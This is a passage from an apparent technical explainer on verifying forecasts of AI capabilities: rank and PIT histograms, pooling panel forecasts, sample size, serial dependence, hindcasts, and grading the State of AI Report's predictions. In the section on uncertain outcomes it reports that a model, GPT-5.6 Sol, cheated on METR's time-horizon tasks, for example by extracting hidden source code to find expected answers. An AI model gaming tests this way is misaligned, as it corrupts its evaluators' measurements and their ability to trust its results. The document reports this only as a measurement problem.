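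The two slopes combine into a shallow U, and the third student's hump fills it in. Every forecast is wrong, but no realistic number of cases would be enough to show this in the combined histogram. Hamill chose the numbers so that the errors cancel almost perfectly. In practice, partial cancellation is more plausible. UCAR warns that when a histogram covers several weather regimes, their biases may average out and make the ensemble look better than it is. Similarly, a model that underestimated progress on coding benchmarks and overestimated it on robotics benchmarks could have a fairly flat histogram overall.

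Hamill's second warning is that a U shape can come from conditional bias as well as from too little spread. Conditional bias means forecasts are too high in some circumstances and too low in others. Suppose an ensemble has the right spread but is one standard deviation too low on all coding benchmarks and one too high on all robotics benchmarks, with equal numbers of each. The ranks would then occur 27%, 16%, 14%, 16% and 27% of the time. This histogram looks much like the one for the ensemble with half the right spread.

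The two faults need different corrections. The modeller should raise the coding forecasts and lower the robotics forecasts, which would make them accurate without widening them. Widening all of them would flatten the histogram but leave both biases in place. Widening would be the best available correction only if nothing known in advance distinguished the cases that come out high from those that come out low.

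Bröcker's remedy is to sort the forecasts into groups and draw a histogram for each, because a reliable forecaster should have a flat histogram in every group. He tried this on medium-range temperature forecasts, grouping them by their expected scores, calculated as if each forecast's own probabilities were right. The forecasts with the best expected scores were the least reliable. They were biased and had too little spread. A single histogram would have mixed them with the more reliable ones.

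The groups must not depend on the outcomes, and grouping by the ensemble's own values can also mislead. Four draws from a wide distribution will sometimes land close together by luck. In those cases, more than the expected 40% of outcomes will fall outside the ensemble, even though nothing is wrong with it. Bröcker proves more generally that each rank is equally likely for a given underlying forecast distribution, but not for a given set of members. Grouping AI forecasts by subject, lead time or forecast date is safer, although each division leaves fewer cases per histogram.

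### Related quantities and imperfect measurements

Hamill also showed that an ensemble can have flat histograms for each variable and still misrepresent how the variables move together. Suppose that two benchmark scores always rise and fall together by equal amounts, but a simulation model treats them as independent. Each score can have a flat histogram, but the simulated sum of the two will have only about 71% of the actual sum's spread, so its histogram will be U-shaped. This matters to anyone using the simulations to estimate how likely AI is to improve at many things at once.

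*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) turns this into a general test. The evaluator picks a function that reduces several values to one, applies it to the outcomes and to each ensemble member, and ranks the outcome's result among those of the members. The average of the values tests their overall level, and the variance tests how far apart they are. Allen and colleagues recommend simple functions like these because the resulting histograms are easy to interpret. For a set of AI benchmarks, the average score would be a natural first choice.

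Errors in measuring the outcome can also distort the histogram. If a simulation describes the share of all possible problems that an AI system could solve, but the published score comes from 50 problems, luck in the choice of problems makes published scores vary more than simulated ones. The histogram then becomes U-shaped even if the simulation is right. Hamill advised accounting for such errors. One way is to add random error of the same typical size to each member before ranking.

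### PIT values for full distributions

When a forecaster gives a full distribution instead of an ensemble, the probability integral transform (PIT) value takes the place of the rank. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome, or F(y) in the notation used for the CRPS.

In the first section's invented example, two forecasts of a Cybench score both had a median of 62%, and the result was 82%. The wide forecast spread its probability evenly from 32% to 92%, so its PIT value is 50/60, or 0.83. The narrow forecast ran from 52% to 72%, so its PIT value is 1. That value alone is enough to discredit the narrow forecast, which gave no probability to a score as high as 82%.

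If the forecasts are right and the distributions have no jumps, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the forecast's 10% point, a 25% chance of falling below its 25% point, and so on. In general, for any u between 0 and 1,

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u,

where Y is the outcome before anyone knows it and F⁻¹(u) is the value below which the forecast puts a share u of its probability. A histogram of PIT values can therefore be read like a rank histogram, with the same slopes, U shapes and humps.

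It also fails to detect the same flaws. In Hamill's example, the share of PIT values below any level p differs from p by at most 0.0032. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes for Hamill's forecaster and three others, and all four histograms were essentially uniform. One of the others was an ideal forecaster who knew everything knowable about each case. Another, the "climatological" forecaster, ignored the current situation and gave the same wide distribution every time. That forecaster is reliable but uninformative, like the one in the first section who always said 40%.

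The CRPS, a proper score, distinguishes these forecasters. The ideal forecaster's expected CRPS is 0.56, Hamill's forecaster gets 0.61, and the climatological forecaster gets 0.80 (lower is better). Hamill's forecaster beats the climatological forecaster, who is reliable but vague, even though every one of Hamill's forecasts is faulty, because the faults are small compared with the information that the climatological forecaster ignores.

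### When the forecast has jumps

Some quantities can take only a few values. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that no AI system will pass a certain test this year, a 50% chance that one will, and a 30% chance that two will. The ordinary PIT value could only be 0.2, 0.7 or 1, so even perfect forecasts of this kind would give an uneven histogram.

The randomised PIT, which *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* traces to Smith (1985), fills the gaps. The forecast's cumulative probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 at one passing system, so if one system passes, the evaluator draws a random number between those limits. If the probabilities are right, 20% of the values will be spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, 50% between 0.2 and 0.7, and 30% between 0.7 and 1, so the histogram will be flat.

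A random draw also works for Metaculus questions when the result falls outside the question's range. If a forecaster puts 15% probability above the upper limit and the result lands there, the exact PIT value is unknown but lies between 0.85 and 1, so a value drawn at random from that range can be used instead. The draws add noise, so two people who evaluate the same small record will get slightly different histograms. They should repeat the draws many times and report how much the histogram varies.

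### What the coverage of an interval can and cannot show

Many forecasters give only an interval. An 80% interval usually runs from the forecast's 10th percentile to its 90th, so it contains the outcome exactly when the PIT value is between 0.1 and 0.9. Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the outcome, is a very coarse check of the PIT values because it only counts how many fall in that range.

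Because it combines the two ends, coverage hides which side the misses fall on. Suppose two forecasters each give 50 intervals at the 80% level:

| Forecaster | Results below the interval | Inside | Above the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 40 | 5 | 80% |
| E | 0 | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Both have perfect coverage, but E's forecasts look too low. If misses were independent and equally likely on either side, all ten would fall on the same side in only about one in 500 records. Counting the misses on each side requires only the intervals and the results, so a forecast record should always include both counts. The section on benchmark ranges gives them for the 2025 AI survey.

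Checking more intervals helps only if they aren't all centred on the median. If every result landed above the forecaster's median, the central 50%, 80% and 90% intervals could still all have the right coverage. Gneiting notes that PIT values are uniform exactly when prediction intervals at all levels have the right coverage. Those intervals must include one-sided ones, such as "below the forecast's 30% point".

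A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject could also reach 80% coverage by giving four absurdly wide intervals for every absurdly narrow one, though none of the intervals would be useful. Comparing coverage between the wide and narrow intervals would reveal this. The same comparison can identify an honest forecaster who is overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others.

### Why a panel of forecasters is not an ensemble

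In an interpretation that Bröcker calls common, an ensemble is a set of independent draws from one underlying forecast distribution. AI surveys often report one number from each respondent, such as the median forecast for a benchmark score. A median is not such a draw, because it is the middle of the respondent's own distribution and leaves out the uncertainty that the respondent would state if asked. Checking where the result falls among these medians therefore doesn't test an ensemble in this sense.

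Suppose 100 experts give medians between 48% and 52%, and each gives an 80% chance of a result between 20% and 80%. Even if every expert is perfectly reliable, most results will fall outside the range of the medians, so a rank histogram built from the medians will have a deep U shape. The narrow range of medians shows only that the experts agree with one another.

To get an ensemble from a panel, someone could pick a respondent at random, draw a value at random from that person's distribution, and repeat. These values come from the pooled distribution, which is the average of all the respondents' probabilities. Its variance has two parts:

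pooled variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

The first part is the respondents' stated uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. For symmetric forecasts, where the mean equals the median, the spread of the medians measures only the disagreement.

Averaging the respondents' quantiles is another way to combine them. Here the combined 10% point is the average of everyone's 10% points, the combined median is the average of the medians, and so on. The results can differ a lot. Suppose that one person spreads the probability evenly over scores from 20% to 60%, and another spreads it evenly from 40% to 80%:

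| Forecast | 80% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 24–56% | 32 points |
| Second person | 44–76% | 32 points |
| Averaged quantiles | 34–66% | 32 points |
| Pooled distribution | 28–72% | 44 points |

Both combinations have a median of 50%. The width of the averaged interval is the average of the two people's interval widths, however much they disagree. The pooled interval is wider because it includes the disagreement. A result of 68% would be inside the pooled interval but outside the averaged one, so the choice of method can determine whether a panel's forecast is a hit or a miss.

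When the forecasts differ more, the two methods can contradict each other completely. If the first person had said 20–40% and the second 60–80%, averaging the quantiles would put all the probability on scores between 40% and 60%. Both people had ruled out those scores, so pooling would give them no probability.

Pooling forecasts that are already reliable makes the combined forecast too wide. The pooled PIT value is the average of the individual PIT values. If two people's PIT values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, their averages will cluster towards the middle and give the histogram a hump, unless the two values always match.

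For example, suppose a benchmark score depends equally on two independent causes, the computing power that companies buy and the quality of their algorithms. One forecaster knows the first cause exactly, the other knows the second, and each gives a correct normal distribution for the cause they don't know. Each forecaster's 80% intervals contain the result 80% of the time. The pooled 80% intervals contain it 96% of the time, and those from averaged quantiles 93%. Both methods give intervals that are too wide here because neither adds one forecaster's knowledge to the other's.

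If the individuals are overconfident, however, the extra width from pooling can bring the combined forecast closer to reliability. Which method works better depends on the panel, and the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results. Neither method can be used with a survey that publishes only its respondents' medians, because these don't show how uncertain each respondent was.

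## What data does verification need?

Reliability diagrams and rank histograms need enough reasonably independent outcomes for luck to average out. The record must also show what each forecaster predicted, when they predicted it, and how each question was resolved.

### How many forecasts a bin needs

If each of n independent events has probability p, the share that happens varies by luck, with a standard error of

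√(p(1 − p)/n).

When events each have probability p, the share that happen falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. For events with a 70% chance, reducing this margin to 10 percentage points takes 81 forecasts, because 1.96 × √(0.21/81) is about 0.10. Filling ten probability bins with that many forecasts each would take roughly 800 resolved questions.

In practice the total is higher, because forecasters don't spread their forecasts evenly over the bins. If only one forecast in twenty falls between 65% and 75%, it takes about 1,600 forecasts to get 81 in that bin. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes 323 forecasts in the bin, four times as many.

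Bins near 0% or 100% need fewer forecasts for the same margin of error. A bin at 90% needs about 35. But a 10-point error matters more there. If events given a 90% chance happen only 80% of the time, they fail to happen 20% of the time, which is twice as often as the forecaster implied.

Exposing a fault takes more forecasts than estimating a frequency to within the same number of points. Suppose that someone says 70% but the events happen only 60% of the time. With 81 forecasts, the consistency bar reaches down to 60%, so the observed frequency has only about an even chance of falling outside it. For an 80% chance of exposing the fault, the bin needs about this many forecasts:

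| Stated probability | How often the events really happen | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 680 |
| 70% | 60% | 170 |
| 70% | 50% | 45 |
| 50% | 65% | 85 |

### How many bars a rank histogram can support

Evaluators usually draw a rank histogram with one bar for each possible rank, so a ten-member ensemble gets 11 bars, which is often too many for a small record. In *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, Claudio Heinrich worked out how many bars a reader can safely judge by eye.

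He first had to find out how uneven a histogram must look before an expert rejects it. He generated 1,000 histograms with preset amounts of unevenness and put printouts in the break room of a statistics group in Oslo. More than 15 statisticians, who did not know that the histograms had no underlying data, labelled 432 of them according to whether they thought the data were uniform.

The statisticians tended to reject a histogram when the average squared gap between its bar heights and 1 exceeded 0.1, with heights scaled so that every bar of a flat histogram would have height 1. This simple rule matched four out of five of their judgements. For example, if five bars contain 27, 13, 20, 27 and 13 of 100 outcomes, the average is 0.098, just under the limit.

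Heinrich then simulated the ranks of reliable ensembles to see how often a reader following the rule would reject them. With 100 outcomes, drawing more than 9 bars pushes this false-rejection rate above 33%. With 60 outcomes, the same happens with more than 6 bars. Wrongly rejecting one reliable ensemble in three is a generous allowance, and stricter limits leave very few bars:

| Outcomes | Bars at a 5% false-rejection rate | At 10% | At 33% |
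|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 50 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A rank histogram with two bars can't show whether an ensemble's spread is right, because a U-shaped histogram has the same number of outcomes in each half. But someone who drew all 11 bars for a reliable ten-member ensemble with 50 outcomes would reject it about 90% of the time under the same rule.

These limits are approximate, since the rule comes from one group of statisticians and did not match a fifth of their judgements. Heinrich suggests that three bars may suit a very small record, since they are enough to show a slope, a U or a hump. He sees little use for more than about ten bars in any record.

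Eleven ranks don't divide evenly into five bars, so the evaluator gives each rank one eleventh of a scale from 0 to 1, places each outcome at a random point within its rank's interval, and then cuts the scale into fifths. The evaluator randomizes PIT values in the same way when a forecast has jumps.

Merging ranks discards information, so it helps only when someone judges the histogram by eye. A formal test should use the original ranks. The usual choice is the chi-squared test, which squares the gap between the actual and expected count at each rank, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting the large faults in the previous section's four-member ensembles, the test would need about 60 outcomes for half the right spread, about 75 for a bias of half a standard deviation, and about 90 for twice the right spread.

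### Why related questions count for less

The calculations so far assume independent outcomes. If outcomes are correlated, so that they tend to go the same way, each new one adds less information than an independent one would. The effective sample size is the number of independent outcomes that would provide as much information as the correlated ones.

Suppose that n events all have probability p and that every pair of them has correlation r. If r were zero, the variance of the share that happens would be p(1 − p)/n. The correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each outcome now shares some of its variation with the n − 1 others. The effective sample size is therefore

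n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 64 questions and a correlation of r = 0.1 between each pair of outcomes, the effective sample size is 64/7.3, or about 9. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in any one pair. If two events each have a 50% chance, it raises the chance that both happen from 25% to 27.5%.

Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. With a correlation r of 0.1 between outcomes, increasing the number of questions from 64 to 640 would make them equivalent to only 9.9 independent ones, and no number of questions could be equivalent to more than 1/r, which is 10. With ten independent outcomes, the margin around a 70% frequency is 28 percentage points. Choosing questions with separate causes helps much more. If the 64 questions fell into 16 unrelated groups of four, with the same correlation within each group, they would be equivalent to about 49 independent questions.

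The outcomes of AI forecasting questions often share causes. A company that releases a much stronger model can set the record on a dozen benchmarks in the same week. If the release is delayed from December to January, every question about those benchmarks with a year-end deadline may resolve "no".

Nobody knows r for a set of AI questions, and estimating it would require many groups of questions with different causes. A cautious evaluator can instead group the questions by the event that settled them and count each group as one outcome. If eight model releases settled 64 questions, the record might provide little more evidence than eight independent outcomes.

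Recruiting more forecasters does not make up for having few resolved questions. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI covered could have given up to 1,263 answers to the three resolved questions about OpenAI's risk levels, but there were only three outcomes. A larger panel shows more precisely what people believed and can show who did better on those questions. But if a surprise at OpenAI raised all three levels, it affected everyone's score at once.

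Updating a forecast doesn't add outcomes. Someone who revises a probability every day for a year has made 365 forecasts of one event. These are useful for comparing accuracy at different lead times, but a reliability diagram that plots them all as separate cases will seem to rest on far more evidence than it does.

### Forecasts that overlap in time

Dependence also arises between successive forecasts. Bröcker (2018) demonstrates this in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* with an artificial series in which each value is 0.95 times the previous one, plus a random shock. Anyone who knows this rule can produce perfectly reliable ensembles by simulating the shocks.

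Bröcker made seven-member ensembles in this way for 100 cases, forecasting ten steps ahead. The ordinary chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.0019, which implies that a reliable ensemble would produce such an uneven histogram only about once in 500 records. An evaluator relying on this test would have rejected the forecasts, although they were reliable by construction. Correcting for the dependence between ranks raised the p-value to 0.72, which is no evidence against them.

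The ordinary test fails because the forecasts overlap. Ten shocks separate each forecast from its outcome, and forecasts made one step apart share nine of them. If those nine are unusually large, both outcomes will rank high in their ensembles. A single chance run of large shocks then produces tall bars in the histogram.

Bröcker also proves that a reliable forecaster's ranks can depend on one another only if the forecasts were made less than one lead time apart. Such a forecaster has already used everything known when making a forecast, including how earlier forecasts turned out, so the ranks of those earlier forecasts can't help predict the new one. If each outcome is known before the next forecast is made, all the ranks are independent and the ordinary test is valid.

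Suppose someone forecasts the best score on a benchmark every January for the end of that year. If the forecasts are reliable, the ranks of the outcomes within the forecasts are independent, even though the scores themselves rise from year to year. If the same person makes a one-year forecast every month, each forecast overlaps with the 11 before it and the 11 after it, so ten years of monthly forecasts contain about 120 cases but only ten separate years. The independence result applies to successive forecasts of one series and doesn't remove the correlation between 64 questions that all resolve on the same day.

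The corrected test estimates the correlations between nearby ranks from the record and adjusts for them. In 1,000 simulated records of 400 cases each, it gave p-values with the right distribution. It needs enough cases to estimate the correlations, and it assumes that the pattern of ranks stays the same throughout the record, which is a strong assumption for AI forecasts. Bröcker (2020), in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, expects that rigorous tests of yes-or-no forecasts will also need extra assumptions when the lead time is longer than one step.

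The effect of the correction varies. In another of Bröcker's experiments, which used 300 forecasts of a simulated fluid made 20 steps ahead, one version of the test gave a p-value of 0.33 with the correction and 0.27 without it. Nobody can tell in advance how much the correction will matter for a set of AI forecasts.

### Seasonal climate forecasts as a guide

Of the fields that routinely verify forecasts, seasonal climate forecasting is probably the closest to forecasting AI capabilities. Its forecasters estimate the chance that a coming summer or winter will be unusually warm, cold, wet or dry. Each place has only one summer and one winter a year, so testing a new model on future seasons would take decades. Forecasters therefore produce hindcasts, which are forecasts of past seasons made by a fixed method that uses only data available before the season began.

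Weisheimer and Palmer (2014), in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, tested a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts this way. The hindcasts started on 1 May and 1 November each year from 1981 to 2010. Each had 51 members and covered the season beginning a month later. They drew reliability diagrams for 21 land regions, and the events were seasons in the top or bottom third for temperature or rainfall.

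With only 30 years of data, they did not rely on the individual points. They fitted a straight line through each diagram, giving more weight to points with more forecasts. The line has a slope of 1 if the forecasts are reliable and 0 if the forecast probabilities say nothing about what happens. Weisheimer and Palmer then redrew the data at random 1,000 times, refitted the line each time, and kept the middle 75% of the slopes as the range of uncertainty. That range determined the grade:

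| Grade | Range of slopes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Includes 1, and all of it beats the long-term average as a forecast | Perfect reliability |
| 4 | All at least 0.5, but does not include 1 | Still very useful for decisions |
| 3 | All above 0, but not good enough for 4 or 5 | Marginally useful |
| 2 | Includes 0 | Not useful |
| 1 | Negative slope | Dangerously useless |

To score a 5, a range must include the value 1, and all of it must also beat the long-term average. The second condition prevents a range that is wide for lack of data from counting as proof of reliability. Forecasts of warm winters in the Sahel scored a 5, while forecasts of dry summers in northern Europe scored a 1. Most temperature forecasts scored 3 or better, and rainfall forecasts did worse.

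The individual grades are somewhat uncertain. There were 168 diagrams, counting both variables, both seasons and both kinds of event. A 75% range misses the true slope about a quarter of the time, so roughly 40 of the ranges probably did. Weisheimer and Palmer say that 30 years is not a large sample, and that we can't assume new forecasts would be reliable if it were used to correct the model's probabilities.

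Even 20 years of hindcasts can make a model look skilful when a longer record would not. Shi, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability*, compared eight models' winter hindcasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation for 1960 to 2001. For one of the European Centre's models, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was a statistically significant 0.45 from 1980 to 2001, but −0.42 from 1960 to 1979 and −0.12 over the whole period.

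Shi and colleagues also examined earlier evidence that such ensembles had too much spread. They calculated a ratio that is above 1 when an ensemble has too much spread and below 1 when it has too little, using thousands of random selections from the available winters. The ratio could easily be above 1 with 20 winters, but with 40 it was below 1 in nearly every selection for all but one model, which suggests too little spread. Any two selections of 40 winters out of 42 share at least 38, so they were bound to give similar results. But the results changed only slightly when they allowed the same winter to appear more than once in a selection.

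The same paper gives an example of effective sample size. An earlier study used 46 forecasts, one starting each year and each covering a four-year average. Because neighbouring forecasts overlapped, Shi and colleagues estimated that there were about 10 independent cases. Simply dividing 46 by the four years each forecast covered gives 11.5.

Seasonal forecasters can lengthen their records by making retrospective forecasts for earlier years. *Atmospheric seasonal forecasts of the twentieth century* compares reliability diagrams for 1900–1929 and 1980–2009. AI forecasters mostly can't do this, because today's benchmarks did not exist 30 years ago and people who already know what happened can't make honest forecasts of it. But a fixed rule for extending a trend can be run on earlier data (see the section on AI trends).

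Another technique from seasonal forecasting would be risky to use with AI. Weisheimer and Palmer measured each observed season against the average of the other 29 years, including later ones, and measured the model's forecasts against the model's own average in the same way. This removes any steady bias from the forecasts and does little harm if the climate changes slowly compared with its variation from year to year. But AI benchmark scores rise quickly, so a hindcast for 2020 that used the average score up to 2026 would already include much of the information it was meant to predict.

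### What a hit rate leaves out

Some well-kept records can't be used to test reliability because they contain no probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it has graded 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

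The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* gives the wording and verdict of all 69 predictions but no probabilities, so the record can't show whether the forecasters were reliable, overconfident or underconfident. About 48% of the predictions came true, which is what a reliable forecaster would get after giving each one about a 48% chance. If the forecasters thought each had an 80% chance, they should have had about 55 hits and were badly overconfident. If they thought each had a 30% chance, they should have had about 21 and were underconfident.

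The missing probabilities also make it impossible to measure discrimination, which is whether forecasters gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. In 2020 the forecasters correctly predicted that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. In 2018 they wrongly predicted that a drug discovered with machine learning would produce positive trial results within a year. They may have been much surer of the first prediction than the second, but readers can't tell from a list without probabilities.

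The hit rate also doesn't show how difficult the questions were. The State of AI Report points out that most of its predictions concern unusual events, and that a forecaster who predicted nothing unusual would score well. This is a fair defence of a 48% hit rate, but readers can't check it without an estimate of how likely each event was beforehand. A simple method is to ask an outsider for probabilities before the outcomes are known and then compare Brier scores.

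The record is also too small to support some of the comparisons drawn from it. The State of AI Report's own analysis of its predictions up to 2024 gives scores of 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics, counting each partially correct prediction as half. There were only four geopolitical predictions, so if one of the two misses had been a hit, that score would have been 63%.

### Rules that settle the outcome

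To be usable, a record needs the following for every question:

- the forecast itself, as a probability or a distribution
- the date of the forecast and the date by which the outcome should be known, which give the lead time
- the exact wording, the source that will settle the question, and what happens if that source disappears
- the outcome, or a note that the question is still open or never resolved

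Verification needs the date of each forecast because forecasting usually gets easier as the deadline approaches. The day before a deadline, a forecaster can often say 2% or 98% and be right. If a record mixes these forecasts with ones made a year earlier, without dates, the earlier forecasts can look much better than they were.

Loose rules leave too much to the grader's judgment. In 2021 the State of AI Report predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best existing accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The best candidate reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, but the prediction still counted as a hit. According to the grading note for a 2023 prediction about AI companies and chip makers, the next edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". One open prediction for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027",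 although artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition.

Predictions graded as partly correct cause a larger problem, because the Brier score and the reliability diagram need a yes or a no. The State of AI Report's hit rate would be 48% if all of these counted as misses and 67% if they all counted as hits. For the ten predictions made in 2025, the range is 20% to 70%. A clear threshold in the original question would have prevented most of this uncertainty.

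The forecasters grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each grade and leave their wrong predictions in the record. This lets outsiders find grades that are too generous, which makes the record much more useful than an accuracy percentage alone.

### Which questions get into the record

Verification needs a set of questions fixed before anyone knows the answers. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* collects the report's best predictions, including the rise of transformers, a type of neural network, in image recognition. Almost any forecaster who had made enough predictions could compile an impressive list of successes. Measuring how often the forecasters were right requires the full list of 69 predictions.

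Selection can also happen unintentionally, because people tend to write questions about developments that seem both important and uncertain. The record supports conclusions only about the kind of question it contains, since a forecaster who is reliable on those questions may not be reliable on routine ones, or on surprises that nobody thought to ask about.

Some questions drop out after the forecast, as the survey's question about persuasion did. Losing a question does no harm if the reason is unrelated to the answer. But if a company withholds disappointing benchmark scores, the questions that resolve will make AI progress look faster than it was, and forecasters who expected slow progress will score worse than they deserve.

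Gaps in the data could affect forecasts of time horizons. METR measures some models long after their release and skips others because its capacity is limited. If its staff mainly skip models they expect to be weak, the measured models will be stronger than the average release. This would matter little for a question about the longest horizon so far, but a lot for one about a typical new model.

### Milestones that have not arrived yet

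For questions about arrival dates, a record lacks outcomes for milestones that have not arrived yet, which is called censoring. Each question resolves when its milestone arrives, so a young record contains mostly early arrivals.

Suppose that at the start of 2025 two people forecast when AI will reach each of ten milestones. For every milestone, forecaster F spreads the probability evenly over the ten years from 2025 to 2034, and forecaster G spreads it over the six years from 2025 to 2030. In fact one milestone arrives each year from 2025 to 2034, so F is right and G expects AI to progress too fast. An evaluator checks both records at the end of 2027, when three milestones have arrived:

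| | Forecaster F | Forecaster G |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival date | End of 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Arrivals so far that came before the median | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Forecast chance of arrival by the end of 2027 | 30% | 50% |
| Milestones that had arrived by then | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

An evaluator who looks only at the three resolved questions will conclude that both forecasters underestimated AI progress, since every milestone came before its median date. This result was inevitable because the record could not include any arrival after 2027. In fact, G overestimated AI progress.

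The solution is to turn each date forecast into a yes-or-no forecast with a deadline that has passed, and to include the milestones that haven't arrived. F gave each of the ten milestones a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and three did. G gave each a 50% chance, which looks too high, but ten milestones are too few to show this convincingly. If G's 50% were right and the milestones were independent, three or fewer would arrive about 17% of the time.

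Ordinary yes-or-no questions have the same problem if they can resolve early. "Will an AI system do this before 2030?" can resolve "yes" in 2027 but usually can't resolve "no" until the end of 2029. Halfway through the period, all the resolved questions may have resolved "yes", so every probability below 100% will look too low. An evaluator should wait for the deadline or, as with the ten milestones, ask what the forecaster expected by today's date. Metaculus has many date questions about AI, so its record is affected by early resolution too.

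The State of AI Report largely avoids censoring by giving every prediction a deadline of about a year, but this means that a prediction that comes true slightly after its deadline counts as wrong. In 2018 its forecasters predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. The State of AI Report graded this a miss in 2019, although by 2022 US export controls centred on chips. A distribution over dates would have shown whether the delay surprised the forecasters.

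The State of AI Report has also graded some predictions before their outcomes were known. One from 2025 said that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026. The report graded it "partial" while noting that the effect on November's results was still unresolved. A record should keep such a question open until the outcome is known.

### When the outcome itself is uncertain

Verification usually treats the outcome as a known fact, but AI measurements can be nearly as uncertain as the forecasts. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. Its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

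| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR thought Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, which makes the highest figure hard to believe.

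Suppose someone had given a 20% chance that Sol's horizon would exceed 24 hours. Under METR's standard method it did not, and the forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.04. Under either of the other treatments it did, and the score is 0.64. Naming the standard method in the question in advance would have given it a clear answer, but that method's confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so luck could still have determined which side of 24 hours the estimate fell on.

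If cheating becomes more common as models improve, leaving out models like Sol would remove the strongest models from the record. It is safer to score the forecast under each reasonable way of handling these models and report how much the result changes. If a forecaster looks reliable under one treatment and unreliable under another, the record isn't enough to determine whether the forecaster is reliable.

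Published outcomes can also change later. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. GPT-5's estimate went from about 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly three and a half hours, so the answer to whether it would exceed three hours would have changed from "no" to "yes", though the model had not changed. The record should therefore name the version of the measurement, and the evaluator should use the version the question specified.

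The growth rate of AI time horizons may be easier to settle than their level. METR treats the average time people took on each task as exact, although some averages come from few attempts. The blog post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries this uncertainty through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons equally leaves their growth rate unchanged. The analysis could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a pattern that could also change the doubling time.

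Some newer evaluations depend on human judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR added a task in November 2026 in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Anyone who forecasts when a model will succeed at this task should specify in advance who will judge the results and by what standard, because a change of judges could otherwise look like progress in AI.

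## What can be tested when few forecasts have resolved?

Suppose a forecaster gave each of 20 events an 80% chance, and 12 of them happened. If the forecasts were reliable, we would expect 16. Twenty outcomes are too few for a useful reliability diagram, but they can still provide evidence for or against the forecaster.

### The exact binomial test

If the forecasts are reliable and the outcomes are independent, the chance that exactly k of the 20 events happen is

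C(20, k) × 0.8<sup>k</sup> × 0.2<sup>20−k</sup>,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of 20. Adding this up for every k from 0 to 12 gives 0.032. A reliable forecaster would therefore do this badly in about one record out of 31, which is below the usual 5% limit for rejecting reliability. The calculation is exact for any number of forecasts, whereas the chi-squared test relies on an approximation that needs a larger sample.

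The figure of 0.032 is right only if the evaluator set out to test whether events happened too rarely. An evaluator who would also have counted too many successes as evidence against the forecasts needs a two-sided test. The simplest way to get one is to double the figure, which gives 0.064, no longer below 5%. The matching 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from 36% to 81%, which just includes 80%.

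Evaluators have to choose the test before they see the results, because reasonable versions of the same test can give very different answers. In *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022) applied a traditional binned test to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, using 80 reasonable ways of drawing the bins. For a single prediction method, the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91.

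### Forecasts with different probabilities

Most forecasters don't say 80% every time. When the probabilities differ, the number of events that happen follows the Poisson-binomial distribution, which a computer can build up one forecast at a time. Before any forecast, the number of events is certainly zero. Each new forecast with probability p then changes the chances by this rule:

new chance of k events = p × (old chance of k − 1) + (1 − p) × (old chance of k).

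For example, with one forecast of 70% and one of 90%, there is a 3% chance that neither event happens, a 34% chance that exactly one does, and a 63% chance that both do. With ten forecasts of each kind, the expected number of events is 16, and the chance of 12 or fewer is 2.7%.

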